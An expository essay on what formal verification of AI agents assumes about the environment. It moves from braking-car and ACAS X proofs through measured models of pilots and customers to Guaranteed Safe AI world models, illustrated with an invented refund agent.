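# Verifying AI agents that act among people: what can replace a physical model of the environment

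## What a proof about a controlled machine assumes about its surroundings

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Chip designers use it routinely, and engineers have extended it to machines that move. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, lists ground robots, railway systems and the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X among the designs that the proof tool KeYmaera X helped to verify. Such a proof covers every situation that its premises allow, including the many that no test will reach.

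A language agent is a system built on a language model that converses and takes actions through software tools. Companies now use such agents in customer service, software engineering and healthcare, where a wrong action can be hard to undo. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing safe behaviour in these agents. They found no system that gives a formally grounded safety guarantee for a whole task. They see translating ordinary language into formal requirements as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models got the meaning right in only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations. The agent's surroundings are another obstacle. A proof about a braking car rests on equations for the car and the road, and nobody has comparable equations for customers, colleagues or opponents. This dependence on equations is easiest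 to see in a proof short enough to do by hand.

### Fifty metres

Control engineers divide a controlled machine and its surroundings into a controller and a plant. The controller chooses the actions. In a car that brakes automatically, it is the software that applies the brakes. The plant is the thing being controlled together with the surroundings that act on it, which here means the car's body and tyres, the road, and a queue of stopped traffic ahead. The controller's actions change the plant, and sensors report the new state back to the controller, forming what engineers call a closed loop. A plant model describes mathematically how the plant's state changes under the controller's actions and outside disturbances. The specification states precisely what the system must or must not bring about, for example that the gap between the car and the queue must never shrink to zero.

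Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, use a car approaching a traffic jam to show why engineers have to analyse the loop over time. Accelerating causes no immediate collision, but it can put the car in a state from which braking can no longer prevent one.

Suppose the car is doing 20 m/s (72 km/h). It needs at most 0.5 s to begin braking once its sensors pick up the queue, it does not speed up in the meantime, and it then loses at least 5 m/s of speed every second. While it reacts, it covers at most 20 × 0.5 = 10 m. After t seconds of braking its speed is at most 20 − 5t, so it stands still within 4 seconds, and in that time it covers at most

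∫₀⁴ (20 − 5t) dt = 80 − 40 = 40 m.

If the gap was more than 50 m when the queue came into view, the car stops short of it.

A real controller decides again and again, and the proof has to cover every round. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, give a machine-checked version for robots, and the car is a simple case of theirs. The proof turns on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every round of the loop preserves. Write d for the gap, v for the speed, b for the weakest braking and ε for the longest delay. The invariant is d > v²/2b: the gap exceeds the distance the car needs to brake to a halt. The controller may put off braking only while d > v²/2b + εv. If it waits, the car uses up at most εv of the gap, and the invariant survives. If it brakes for a time t, the speed falls to v − bt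 and the gap shrinks by vt − bt²/2. Since

v²/2b − (vt − bt²/2) = (v − bt)²/2b,

the gap still exceeds the braking distance from the new, lower speed. Braking harder than b only leaves more room. A gap that always exceeds the braking distance is never zero, which is the specification. With v = 20, b = 5 and ε = 0.5 the condition for waiting comes to 40 + 10 = 50 m again.

The premises are of quite different kinds.

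| Premise | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Distance is speed accumulated over time, and speed is acceleration accumulated over time | Physics |
| The brakes slow the car by at least 5 m/s² | Measurement: brake tests on a stated range of surfaces |
| Braking begins within 0.5 s | Measurement: timing of sensors, software and brakes |
| The speed is at most 20 m/s and the gap more than 50 m | Measurement: sensor readings, with a margin for error |
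| The queue stays where it is | An assumption about other drivers |

Only the top row is a law. The measured quantities can vary from car to car and day to day, so Mitsch and colleagues leave their bounds as symbols. The proof holds for any positive b and ε, and an engineer can put in a more pessimistic figure for a wet road without redoing the proof. The environment assumption is what a proof assumes about how everything outside the verified system behaves. For the braking software, it covers the behaviour of the tyres, the road and the people in the queue.

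### The general form

Most safety proofs about controlled machines have the same shape:

*For every initial state in a stated set, and every disturbance in a stated set, the closed loop satisfies the specification.*

A disturbance here means a full history of outside influences, such as the road's grip at each moment of the stop. The initial states for the car are all those with speed at most 20 m/s and a gap above 50 m. The disturbances are all histories in which braking never falls below 5 m/s², no delay exceeds half a second and the queue does not move.

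Notations differ in where they put the surroundings. Platzer writes P → [α]Q, meaning that if P holds at the start, then Q holds after every possible run of α, where α contains both the controller and the physics. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry instead give the verifier separate models of the system S and the environment E, along with a property Φ. The verifier returns yes or no, usually with a counterexample if the answer is no. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) has the equivalent E, M ⊨ P and explains that a separate E makes the assumptions about the environment explicit. Somebody has to write E down before the verifier can run. For example, nobody can determine whether 50 metres is enough for a car to stop without knowing about its brakes.

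### What is possible and what is likely

The set of disturbances in the car proof includes everything from barely adequate brakes to excellent ones, but gives no probabilities for them. This is called nondeterminism, and it means that a proof must cover every possible behaviour. *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (2019) explains that in automated planning, a plan that reaches its goal whichever of the possible outcomes occur is called a "strong" solution.

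A probabilistic model of the environment assigns a probability to each possible outcome. In an example from *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021), a robot that tries to move east succeeds with probability 0.6 and stays put with probability 0.4. Probabilities can also represent noisy sensors or people wandering about. The guarantee is then probabilistic too. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) gives the example of a server that must have at most a 2% chance of taking more than a second to reply.

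Suppose the brakes fall short of 5 m/s² on one stop in a thousand. A nondeterministic model has to include these weak stops among the possible behaviours, so 50 m is no longer enough, and the engineer must either lengthen the gap or explicitly exclude such stops. In a probabilistic model, each stop has at least a 99.9% chance of being safe, but over a thousand independent stops the chance of at least one overrun can be as high as 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the weak stops cluster in icy weeks, they are not independent and that figure is wrong. A nondeterministic guarantee requires knowing only which behaviours are possible, but the system must remain safe under the worst of them. A probabilistic guarantee also requires knowing how often those behaviours occur and how they depend on one another.

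Many models combine nondeterminism and probability. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that, in the analysis of security systems, it is natural to leave an attacker's moves nondeterministic and to use probability for random events, such as key generation. Where the probabilities are poorly known, "uncertain" Markov models include that uncertainty in the calculation.

Mitsch and colleagues model moving obstacles, which may be people, nondeterministically, so an obstacle may move in any direction at any speed up to a maximum V. For the car, the required gap grows by V times the 4.5 seconds it takes to stop, so a queue that could roll backwards at 2 m/s increases the gap from 50 m to 59 m. No controller can prevent somebody from running into a stationary car, so the property they prove, called passive safety, is only that the machine never collides while it is moving. They also prove a stronger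 property, that the machine leaves others enough room to stop, but for this they must assume how hard the others can brake and how quickly they react.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, suggest using nondeterminism to model people more generally. A nondeterministic model lists the things people might do, and that list can grow too long to be useful. For a car in rush-hour traffic, Seshia and colleagues expect such a broad model to produce too many spurious bug reports, which describe failures that could happen in the model but not on the street.

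### Verifying against a model, validating the model

On a wet road where the brakes can slow the car at only 4 m/s², it needs 10 + 50 = 60 m to stop. A controller designed around the 50 m figure will drive the car into the queue even though the proof contains no mistake.

Verification, in the sense used by formal methods, shows that a model satisfies a specification. Validation checks whether the model describes the real thing well enough for the purpose in hand. (In the literature on computer simulation, which *Grounds for trust* (2019) surveys, "verification" means checking that a program computes its mathematical model correctly, while "validation" has much the same meaning as here.) Platzer illustrates the difference with a textbook proof about a bouncing ball, in a file named after the ball. If the file is renamed "car", the proof still succeeds, but no car has become any safer. Mitsch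 and colleagues write that formal verification "cannot show whether or not the model is realistic". The computer scientist Avra Cohn made the same point about hardware, in a passage that *Theorem Proving and Algebra* (2021) discusses. She noted that verification compares a model of the chip, not the physical chip itself, with a model of what its designers intended.

Validation therefore has to come from measurement, some of which can happen while the machine is running. Platzer describes ModelPlex, a method that derives a runtime monitor from the verified model, along with a proof that the monitor is correct. The monitor compares each observed change of state with the changes that the model permits, and switches to a safe fallback when they disagree. The proof about the ball, for example, assumes that it loses no speed when it bounces. Real balls do lose speed, so they violate the monitor.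 On the wet road, a similar monitor would register 4 m/s² instead of the 5 that the model assumes. Such a monitor helps only if sensors can measure the relevant quantity and the alarm comes early enough for the fallback to work.

### What physics supplies

Lee (2015) argues in *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems* that deterministic models, such as differential equations, have been central to both the industrial and the digital revolution. The laws in these models are stable, so the relation between speed and distance will be the same next year. Dalrymple and colleagues see good reason to think that the best current physics is completely accurate within certain domains. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about parameters, which an engineer can measure, for example by braking on a hundred surfaces and recording the worst result.

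Measurement errors are also bounded, and small errors have small effects. If the speedometer reads up to 2% low, the car may be doing 20.4 m/s when it shows 20. The stopping distance then rises from 50 m to about 51.8 m, which a modest margin covers.

The proof also assumes that the surroundings do not respond to it. This is so ordinary in engineering that it is seldom mentioned. Tarmac does not become slippery because someone publishes a figure for its grip. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) builds this assumption into its definition of an environment assertion, which is a statement that holds whatever the machine does.

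People's walking speeds and reaction times can be measured, and their bodies obey mechanics. But no known law predicts a customer's next decision from the last message the customer read, so there is no agreed list of parameters to measure and no established limit on how wrong a prediction may be. Dalrymple and colleagues think it "dubious" to presuppose a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate. People can also learn how a system works and change what they do, and Jackson named human habits among the things that a new system may alter in ways that are very hard to predict.

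### A refund agent and three requirements

Take an invented case. A shop gives a language agent the job of handling refunds. The agent reads customers' messages, looks up orders, writes replies, asks a manager for approval and sends payments. The shop sets three requirements:

- R1: no refund above £100 leaves without a manager's approval.
- R2: no customer owed a refund is talked out of claiming it.
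- R3: fraudulent refunds stay below 1% of sales for a year.

A shop could reasonably want all three requirements, and it needs them together. An agent that paid nobody would meet R1 and R3. An agent that paid everyone who asked, up to £100, would meet R1 and give nobody a reason to drop a claim, but it would probably fail R3 once people heard about it.

Software engineers dealt with the difference between R1 and the other two long before language agents existed. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) uses the example of a turnstile at a zoo entrance. The requirement is that nobody enters without paying, but the controlling software cannot observe anyone entering. It can detect a coin and a push on the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier. A programmer can implement a requirement directly only if it mentions only events that the machine shares with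 its surroundings, constrains only events that the machine controls, and depends only on what has already happened. "Nobody enters without paying" does not meet these conditions, so the engineers add two facts about the turnstile: a visitor must push before entering, and a locked barrier does not move. Given those facts, software that locks the barrier at the right moments keeps entries from exceeding payments. Jackson later expressed this reasoning as E, S ⊢ R, meaning that the requirement R must follow from the environment assertion E and the machine's specification S.

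R1 passes the three tests as it stands. The payment and the recorded approval are both events in the shop's software, the agent's software controls the payment, and the approval comes first. R1 is a boundary property, a requirement stated only over the actions that leave the agent's software. R2 and R3 are outcome properties, which concern what happens in the world afterwards, including through people's decisions. If a customer reads a discouraging reply and closes the window, the software may never register that as a decision. Jackson gives a similar example of a passenger who gives up waiting for a lift and walks away, which is an event private to the environment. R3 depends on who is lying, which the payment records do not show, and it covers a year, during which the liars can share information with each other.

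*Soteria* (2026) defines an agent by its language model, its tools, the state of its external environment and a set of specifications. It counts a run as useful if the final state reflects the intended outcome, for instance that "the correct refund is issued". Tool calls change the environment's state, and a customer's decision is included only to the extent that it shows up in that state.

In the general form, the set of disturbances for R1 can contain every message a customer could type, because none matters as long as payments pass through the software that checks for approval and the approval record is genuine. For R2, the set has to describe what customers do after reading what the agent wrote. For R3, it has to describe how many people will try to cheat the shop in the coming year and how good at it they will become. A refund conversation has nothing like the zoo's steel barrier, which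 connected what the software controlled with what visitors did.

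## Measured models of how people act

Engineers have modeled people mathematically since the Second World War. *Human Operator Modeling and Lie-Derivative Based Control* (2009) traces the practice, called manual control theory, to feedback engineers who needed models of human performance in military tasks such as tracking a target with an anti-aircraft gun. The theory's premise is that, for certain tasks, the same kind of mathematical function describes a human operator and an inanimate controller. If customers behaved that regularly, an engineer could measure the refund agent's environment much as she measures a road surface.

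### A gain, an integrator and a delay

The best-known result of this work is the crossover model, which the American engineer Duane McRuer developed for aircraft pilots. McRuer and Ezra Krendel set it out in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (1974), a volume from AGARD, NATO's advisory group on aerospace research. Picture a pilot who watches a needle showing how far the aircraft's nose is from the desired angle, and who moves the stick to bring the needle back to zero. *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (2019) describes the model as an assembly of the pilot, Yₕ, and the aircraft, Yₚ. Together they behave like

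Yₕ(jω) · Yₚ(jω) = ω_c · e^(−jωτ) / jω.

Here ω is the frequency of the needle's wobble, ω_c is a gain, 1/jω is an integrator, which accumulates corrections over time, and the exponential is a delay of τ seconds. Leaving aside outside disturbances, this says that the error e shrinks at a rate proportional to what it was τ seconds ago:

de/dt = −ω_c · e(t − τ).

The formula describes the pilot and aircraft together, and the pilot's part of it depends on the aircraft. Pilots adapt to the aircraft they fly, whereas a car's tyres do not adapt to its brakes. Some aircraft turn a fixed stick position into a steady rate of rotation. These aircraft already integrate the pilot's input, so the pilot acts as a simple gain with a delay. In a more sluggish aircraft, the pilot has to anticipate. MathWorks, which sells the model as a software block, notes that the pilot's term changes correspondingly when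 the aircraft's dynamics change.

The task itself produces much of this regularity. It has a fixed goal, gives the pilot one signal to watch and one control to move, and shows the result at once. Most other ways of steering also work badly. The equation above is stable only if ω_c · τ is less than π/2, so with a delay of 0.3 s, the pilot can correct at a rate of at most about 5.2 times the error per second. If the pilot corrects faster than that, the corrections arrive so late that they enlarge the swings, and if the pilot corrects much more slowly, the error persists. Pilots trained to keep the needle near zero therefore can't differ much in how fast they correct.

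The model soon fails outside such tasks. It holds only near the crossover frequency, where the loop's amplification falls to one, and MathWorks warns against using it for sudden inputs such as a step. Stapleford, McRuer and Magdaleno wrote in *Pilot Describing Function Measurements in a Multiloop Task* that pilots' behaviour is generally nonlinear and time-varying. Later models apply somewhat more widely. *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* (2020), for instance, proposes a simulated pilot that adapts when the aircraft's behaviour is uncertain. All of these models still apply only to someone who is trying to hold a known quantity at a known value.

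### The pilot assumed in collision avoidance

Aircraft collision avoidance is a better test because the pilot receives a message and has to decide whether to act on it. Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). If another aircraft comes dangerously close, usually within the last minute before a possible collision, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, such as an instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, which the pilot then has to carry out. ACAS X is the designated successor to TCAS.

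*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how two such systems, TCAS and ACAS X, model the pilot. TCAS projects the aircraft's path assuming that the pilot does nothing for five seconds and then applies a constant vertical acceleration. It picks the direction, up or down, that gives more separation, and then the mildest advisory that gives enough separation. ACAS X instead uses a table of scores that its designers optimised against a probabilistic model. In that model, the other aircraft accelerates at random and the pilot's delay follows a geometric distribution, so a pilot who has not yet responded has the same chance of starting to respond in each new second.

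Engineers also test these systems against encounter models, statistical models of how aircraft fly when they are near one another. They fitted one generation of these models to nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. Few models of human behavior are based on data of that quality. Between 1970 and 2025, jet traffic grew eightfold while the risk of a mid-air collision fell by a factor of nearly a hundred, to roughly one in 650 million flight hours. Air traffic control and training contributed to this decline, as did TCAS.

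The assumed response matters a great deal, as a calculation like the one for the braking car shows. An aircraft is flying level when it receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 ft/min, or 25 ft/s. Another aircraft at the same height will be within 500 ft horizontally in 12 seconds. The standard pilot waits 5 seconds and then accelerates upwards at a quarter of g, about 8 ft/s². Reaching 25 ft/s takes 3.1 s and 39 ft of climb, which leaves 3.9 s at full rate:

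39 + 25 × 3.9 ≈ 136 ft.

These systems exist to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically. The standard pilot avoids one. A pilot who waits 8 seconds has climbed only 61 ft, and one who starts on time but pulls up half as hard has climbed 97 ft, both too little to avoid it.

*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) proves when an advisory is safe, assuming that the pilot begins to comply within δ seconds and then accelerates at a_lo or more. The ACAS X specification sets these values at 5 seconds and g/4 for a first advisory, and 3 seconds and g/3 for a strengthened one. Within those limits the model is nondeterministic. Until δ runs out, the pilot may accelerate in any way up to a limit, including in the wrong direction, and afterwards may climb or descend harder than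 the advisory asks. For each advisory, the proof identifies the relative positions and speeds from which no permitted behaviour leads to a near mid-air collision.

The team compared this result with the score table in a development version of ACAS X, at 648 billion states, each a combination of positions, speeds and any earlier advisory. In some states, the table gave an advisory that failed the proven condition although another would have met it. The team sent these states to the developers as test cases. Of about 196 billion states with no earlier advisory, 10.4 billion had no advisory that met the condition even if the pilot reacted at once. The number rose to 13.5 billion if the pilot took 5 seconds to react and might accelerate at up to g/2 during that time.

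This proof assumes that the other aircraft flies in a straight line. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) proves safety for every manoeuvre the other aircraft can make within given limits, but still assumes that the pilot who receives the advisory follows it. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which reworks part of the earlier proof, again lists the pilot's reaction time as an assumption.

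### How pilots respond in the air

Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, checked that assumption for EUROCONTROL, the European air navigation organisation. They used a year of radar recordings from the busiest European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours, and examined 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds. (For some of these the radar data did not show the required vertical speed, so they could not grade them.)

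They graded the pilots in two ways. One compares the aircraft's vertical speed with a fixed threshold. This penalizes a pilot who was climbing fast when told to level off and who is correctly reducing the climb rate but still climbing 8 seconds later. The other checks whether the vertical speed has changed as much as it should have by then, given the standard 5-second delay and quarter-g acceleration.

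| Response 8 seconds after the advisory | Fixed thresholds | Allowing for the standard response | The same, climb advisories only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 38% | 55% | 30% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% | 41% |
| None | no separate category | 9% | 24% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% | 3% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% | 3% |

The second method is fairer and removes nearly all of the "opposite" responses. Even with this method, only 55% of pilots responded as the design assumes. The share was far lower for climb advisories, which require more of the pilot than levelling off does.

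Lateness explains only part of this. Of the 35 pilots who had not responded to a climb advisory after 8 seconds, 20 had still not responded at 12 seconds. Of the other 15, two were moving the wrong way and 13 were no longer under an advisory. If response delays followed a geometric distribution with a mean of five seconds, only about 41% of the 35, or 14 pilots, would still not have responded four seconds later. The actual number was 20, even on the generous assumption that all 13 pilots whose advisories ended had begun to respond. The sample is small, but it suggests two groups of pilots, those who are slow and those who have decided not to comply.

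The radar data don't show why pilots fail to comply with advisories. A common explanation is that pilots at low altitude can see the other aircraft, but Michalski and Drozdowski also found plenty of non-compliance at higher altitudes. Pilots sometimes receive conflicting instructions. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, one crew followed an air traffic controller whose instruction contradicted their TCAS advisory, and their aircraft collided with another.

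Compliance looks better in experiments. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, report that pilots complied for 96.6% of an advisory's duration on average, but complied fully in only 68% of runs. A proof has to use the 68% figure, because a short lapse at the wrong moment can be enough to cause a collision.

None of this refutes the theorem of Jeannin and colleagues, which says what happens if pilots comply. It does limit how many real encounters the theorem covers. The effect on a probabilistic guarantee is easier to put into figures. Katz and colleagues cite estimates that TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and both pilots respond. Suppose that each pilot independently fails to respond 10% of the time, and that an unresponsive pilot is no better than an aircraft without TCAS.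 The remaining risk is then

0.81/62 + 0.18/8 + 0.01 ≈ 0.046,

so the reduction is about 22-fold. If weak responses count as failures too, the failure rate is 41% and the reduction only about fourfold. That is too pessimistic, since a weak climb is better than none, but the range shows how much of the benefit depends on one human parameter. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002) likewise concludes that deficient responses would seriously degrade the benefit.

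Jeannin and colleagues leave δ as a symbol, so an engineer can respond by changing it from 5 seconds to 8, though alarms would then come earlier and more often. But no value of δ covers a pilot who never responds, so the industry has also tried to make the assumption true. IATA, the airlines' association, planned to add compliance indicators based on the fairer method to its data service in 2025, and Airbus offers an autopilot function that helps crews fly the advisory.

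### Operators who make mistakes

Task models describe longer procedures. An analyst writes down the steps an operator is supposed to perform, with the conditions for starting, repeating and finishing each one. A program called a model checker then explores every state that the task model and a model of the device can reach together.

Real operators make errors, so the method in *Generating phenotypical erroneous human behavior to evaluate human-automation interaction using model checking* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, 2012) generates them automatically. It takes the correct procedure and produces versions in which the operator omits a step, jumps to another, repeats one or inserts an action that does not belong. The analyst caps the number of errors, and the model checker checks every combination up to the cap. In a case study of a radiation therapy machine, the method found a dangerous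 situation caused by a generated error. Bolton and colleagues then changed the design and showed that the change removed the problem.

This needs a correct procedure to start from, but no probabilities and no theory of why people err. In the refund example, the manager's procedure is to open the request, check the order, and approve or refuse. A model checker could find that when requests appear in a list, an accidental second click on "approve" lands on the next request, so that a £400 refund goes out that nobody meant to approve. Customers have no such procedure, so a customer who answers an offer with a question about delivery hasn't skipped a step.

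### Noisily rational choice

For people without a procedure, the usual model starts from what they want. Let Q(a) be how good action a is for the person. The noisily rational model, also called Boltzmann rationality, says that

P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(a′)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions. People choose better actions more often, and β says how much more often. With two options worth 1 and 0, β = 2 gives the better one a probability of e²/(e² + 1), or 88%, and β = 0.5 gives it 62%. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and as β grows the person approaches perfect rationality.

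Roboticists use the model to predict where a pedestrian will walk. It predicts poorly when a person has a goal that the designer left out. Someone who bends down for a dropped key is behaving sensibly, but seems irrational under a model whose only goals are doors. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac and colleagues (2018) therefore treat β as a measure of how much the robot should rely on its model, which the robot updates as it observes the person move.

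The update is Bayes' rule. Suppose the robot starts out equally unsure between β = 2 and β = 0.5, so it gives the better option a 75% chance. The person takes the worse one. That had a probability of 12% under β = 2 and 38% under β = 0.5, so the weight on β = 0.5 rises to

0.38 / (0.38 + 0.12) = 76%.

After a second such choice it is 91%, and the robot gives the better option only a 65% chance. The robot's forecast spreads over more of the room, and the robot stays farther from the person. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) adds a step that mixes a little of the original belief back in at each update, so confidence can recover when the person becomes predictable again.

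Fisac and colleagues compared a robot that re-estimated β with two that kept it fixed. All three did about equally well when the model explained the person's motion. When the person had a goal or avoided an obstacle that the model lacked, the robot that re-estimated β was both safer and more efficient. They claim that trajectories are free of collisions with high probability, which is weaker than the worst-case proof for the braking car. They left models in which the person and robot respond to each other for future work.

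Much of the method's value depends on having a safe fallback. A robot that can no longer predict what a pedestrian will do can slow down and keep away. A refund agent that can no longer predict what a customer will do could pass the conversation to a colleague, but the customer may already have read a harmful message.

### Goals and errors look alike

Predicting what people will do is enough for avoiding collisions, but it doesn't seem to be enough for R2, the rule that no customer owed a refund is talked out of claiming it. A customer who drops a £30 claim may have decided that the money is not worth the trouble, or may have wanted it and given up because a reply was misleading, and the behaviour is the same in both cases.

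The noisily rational formula already has this problem. Replacing β by −β and Q by −Q leaves every probability unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel, so a person who mostly gets what she wants is indistinguishable from one who wants the opposite and mostly fails. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split a person into a set of preferences and a planner that turns preferences into actions, and show that any preferences fit the observed behaviour given a suitable planner. They also show that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be, such as that the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does. Inferring a person's preferences therefore requires something besides her behaviour,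 such as an assumption about which actions count as mistakes.

How damaging this is depends on how accurate such assumptions have to be. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, tried to learn the planner from data, with some added assumptions to get around the impossibility. Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong bias, but the losses from the approximations needed to make it learnable outweighed the gain. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied slight errors in the assumed model and constructed tiny biases that make the inferred preferences wrong by an arbitrarily large amount. They also showed that under further conditions, which they consider reasonable, the error in the preferences grows at most in proportion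 to the error in the model. Better psychology then gives better inferences, but somebody has to argue that the conditions hold for the people in question.

### A customer model for R2

The shop can avoid part of this difficulty for R2, because "talked out of" is mainly a claim about causes. It can randomly assign customers to see either the agent's reply or a neutral one, then compare how many in each group drop a valid claim, without needing to know what any of them wanted.

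Suppose claiming is worth 1 to a customer, dropping the claim is worth 0, and β is 2. Then 12% of customers drop their claims even when the reply is neutral. If a discouraging reply makes claiming seem worth only 0.5, the share rises to 1/(1 + e), or 27%, so the reply leads about 15 more customers in a hundred to give up their money. The model cannot support R2 as the shop wrote it, because "no customer" allows no exceptions, and the model gives every option some probability whatever the agent writes. It could support a weaker requirement, such as that the agent's replies raise the share of dropped claims by no more than one percentage point. With 10,000 customers in each group, the shop could measure the difference to within about 0.9 points either way.

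Such a test covers only the replies the shop tried. ACAS X has 16 advisories and a code for "clear of conflict", so engineers can measure how pilots respond to each type. A shop could do the same by limiting the agent to twenty approved replies whenever a customer is deciding whether to claim, and testing all twenty. But an agent that writes freely produces replies no customer has seen before. To cover those, the shop needs a rule that predicts how much any given text will change the value a customer puts on claiming. Neither the crossover model nor the pilot data provides such a rule. Language-model user simulators, which play the customer, are one attempt to provide it.

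## World models that include people

Dalrymple and colleagues propose Guaranteed Safe AI, a family of approaches that use three components to give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee. A world model describes mathematically how anything the AI might write or do would affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification in the modelled world, or bounds the probability that it fails.

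Without a world model, a verifier can check only how the AI's outputs relate to its inputs, which is enough for the approval rule R1 but not for R2 or R3.

In the formal definition, the world model m takes a state s and an action a, and returns a set of probability distributions over what the agent observes next and what state the world is in next:

m(s, a) ⊆ Δ(O × S).

Suppose a customer with a valid £30 claim has just read a reply. The model might put the chance that she drops the claim anywhere between 5% and 20%, so the verifier has to allow for 20%. This range defines a set of probability distributions. A model is an ordinary probabilistic one if the set contains a single distribution, and nondeterministic if it contains every distribution over the possible outcomes. Anything in between lets the modeller combine known probabilities with what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where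 nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.

Dalrymple and colleagues also sketch a definition of harm, which fits R2 quite well. An event harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than some default, and an alternative event would have led to a better outcome. For the customer, the default is having her £30. The reply harms her if she gives up after reading it and would have persisted after reading a neutral one. Nobody can observe what she would have done, so the world model has to supply it. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition a starting point and expect it to be hard to use in a complex model.

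### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The right-hand column applies their levels to the refund agent.

| Level | World model | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data | An agent trained on old refund chats |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A language model that plays the customer |
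| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, tested by whether it gives enough weight to models that people have proposed | Many weighted theories of why customers give up |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | A theory of giving up that consumer researchers have checked line by line |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws | Nothing available for customers' decisions |
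| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | R1, whatever customers type |

Level 5 gives the strongest guarantee but suits very few requirements. R2 fails at that level because in some possible world every customer gives up after any reply. Even R1 reaches Level 5 only with respect to customers, since it still depends on the payment software and the computer it runs on.

Engineers have written world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that this will work for AI systems that deal directly with human users or the world economy, so they turn to machine learning. A language model could write the world model as a probabilistic program, which is a simulation that includes random choices, and people could read and audit its code. Alternatively, a system could learn a distribution over theories from data. This addresses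 the problem that many learned models tend to be confidently wrong in new situations.

Suppose all the discouraging replies in the shop's records were also long. The records would then fit both the theory that length makes customers give up and the theory that discouragement does. For a short, discouraging reply, the first theory predicts that 12% of customers will give up, and the second predicts 27%. A learner that keeps both theories can report that the rate is uncertain, whereas one that keeps only the length theory will report 12%. Keeping several theories doesn't help if the learner never generated the true one. Exact calculation over all theories is also usually intractable, so the learner has to approximate.

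### What the framework concedes about people

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of people can be both accurate and interpretable, because such a model would itself amount to artificial general intelligence. Their alternative is a nondeterministic model, which gives up some accuracy to stay interpretable. The modeller lists a set of possible behaviours for each person, some of which may be random. They also allow a single system to combine rigorous models of its sensors with weaker models of its dealings with people.

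This approach uses a set of possible customer behaviours instead of predicting what customers will do. As in the car proof, the theorem applies if the real behaviour is in the set. The difficulty is in choosing the set, as R3 shows. Suppose the shop sells 100,000 orders a year, all at the same price, so that R3 allows fewer than 1,000 fraudulent refunds. If any customer may lie, the set includes a year in which all of them do, and the agent must refuse more than 99% of false claims. If at most 3% of customers lie, there are at most 3,000 false claims, and refusing just over two-thirds of them is enough.

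The proof is easy in both cases, but its conclusion depends on the 3% figure. Dalrymple and colleagues see a benefit in making developers state such assumptions, because regulators and the public can then challenge them. But the shop still has to estimate the figure, and last year's fraud rate is only a guide to next year's.

### The price of a small error

World models will sometimes be wrong, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for what that costs. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a guarantee proved over n steps holds in the real world with probability at least

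(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If a step is one reply and the customer's response, then ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000 give 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. To get 99% over the same thousand replies, ε has to be about 0.00001, or one error in 100,000. The true percentage may be higher, since the model can be wrong about a customer without any requirement failing.

The bound on ε has to hold at every step, whatever has happened before, and not just on average. If a trick for making false claims spreads one week and the error rate rises to one in fifty, the formula gives 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰ for a thousand replies that week, which is practically zero.

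Dalrymple and colleagues do not say how to measure ε. For a nondeterministic model, the shop could count how often a customer does something the model ruled out. If that never happens in N trials, the shop can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/N, so showing an ε of 0.00001 takes about 300,000 replies with no misses. A large retailer could collect that many. But a model that allows the customer to do anything has an ε of zero and cannot be used to prove R2. A low ε is useful only if the model also excludes the behaviour that would break the requirement.

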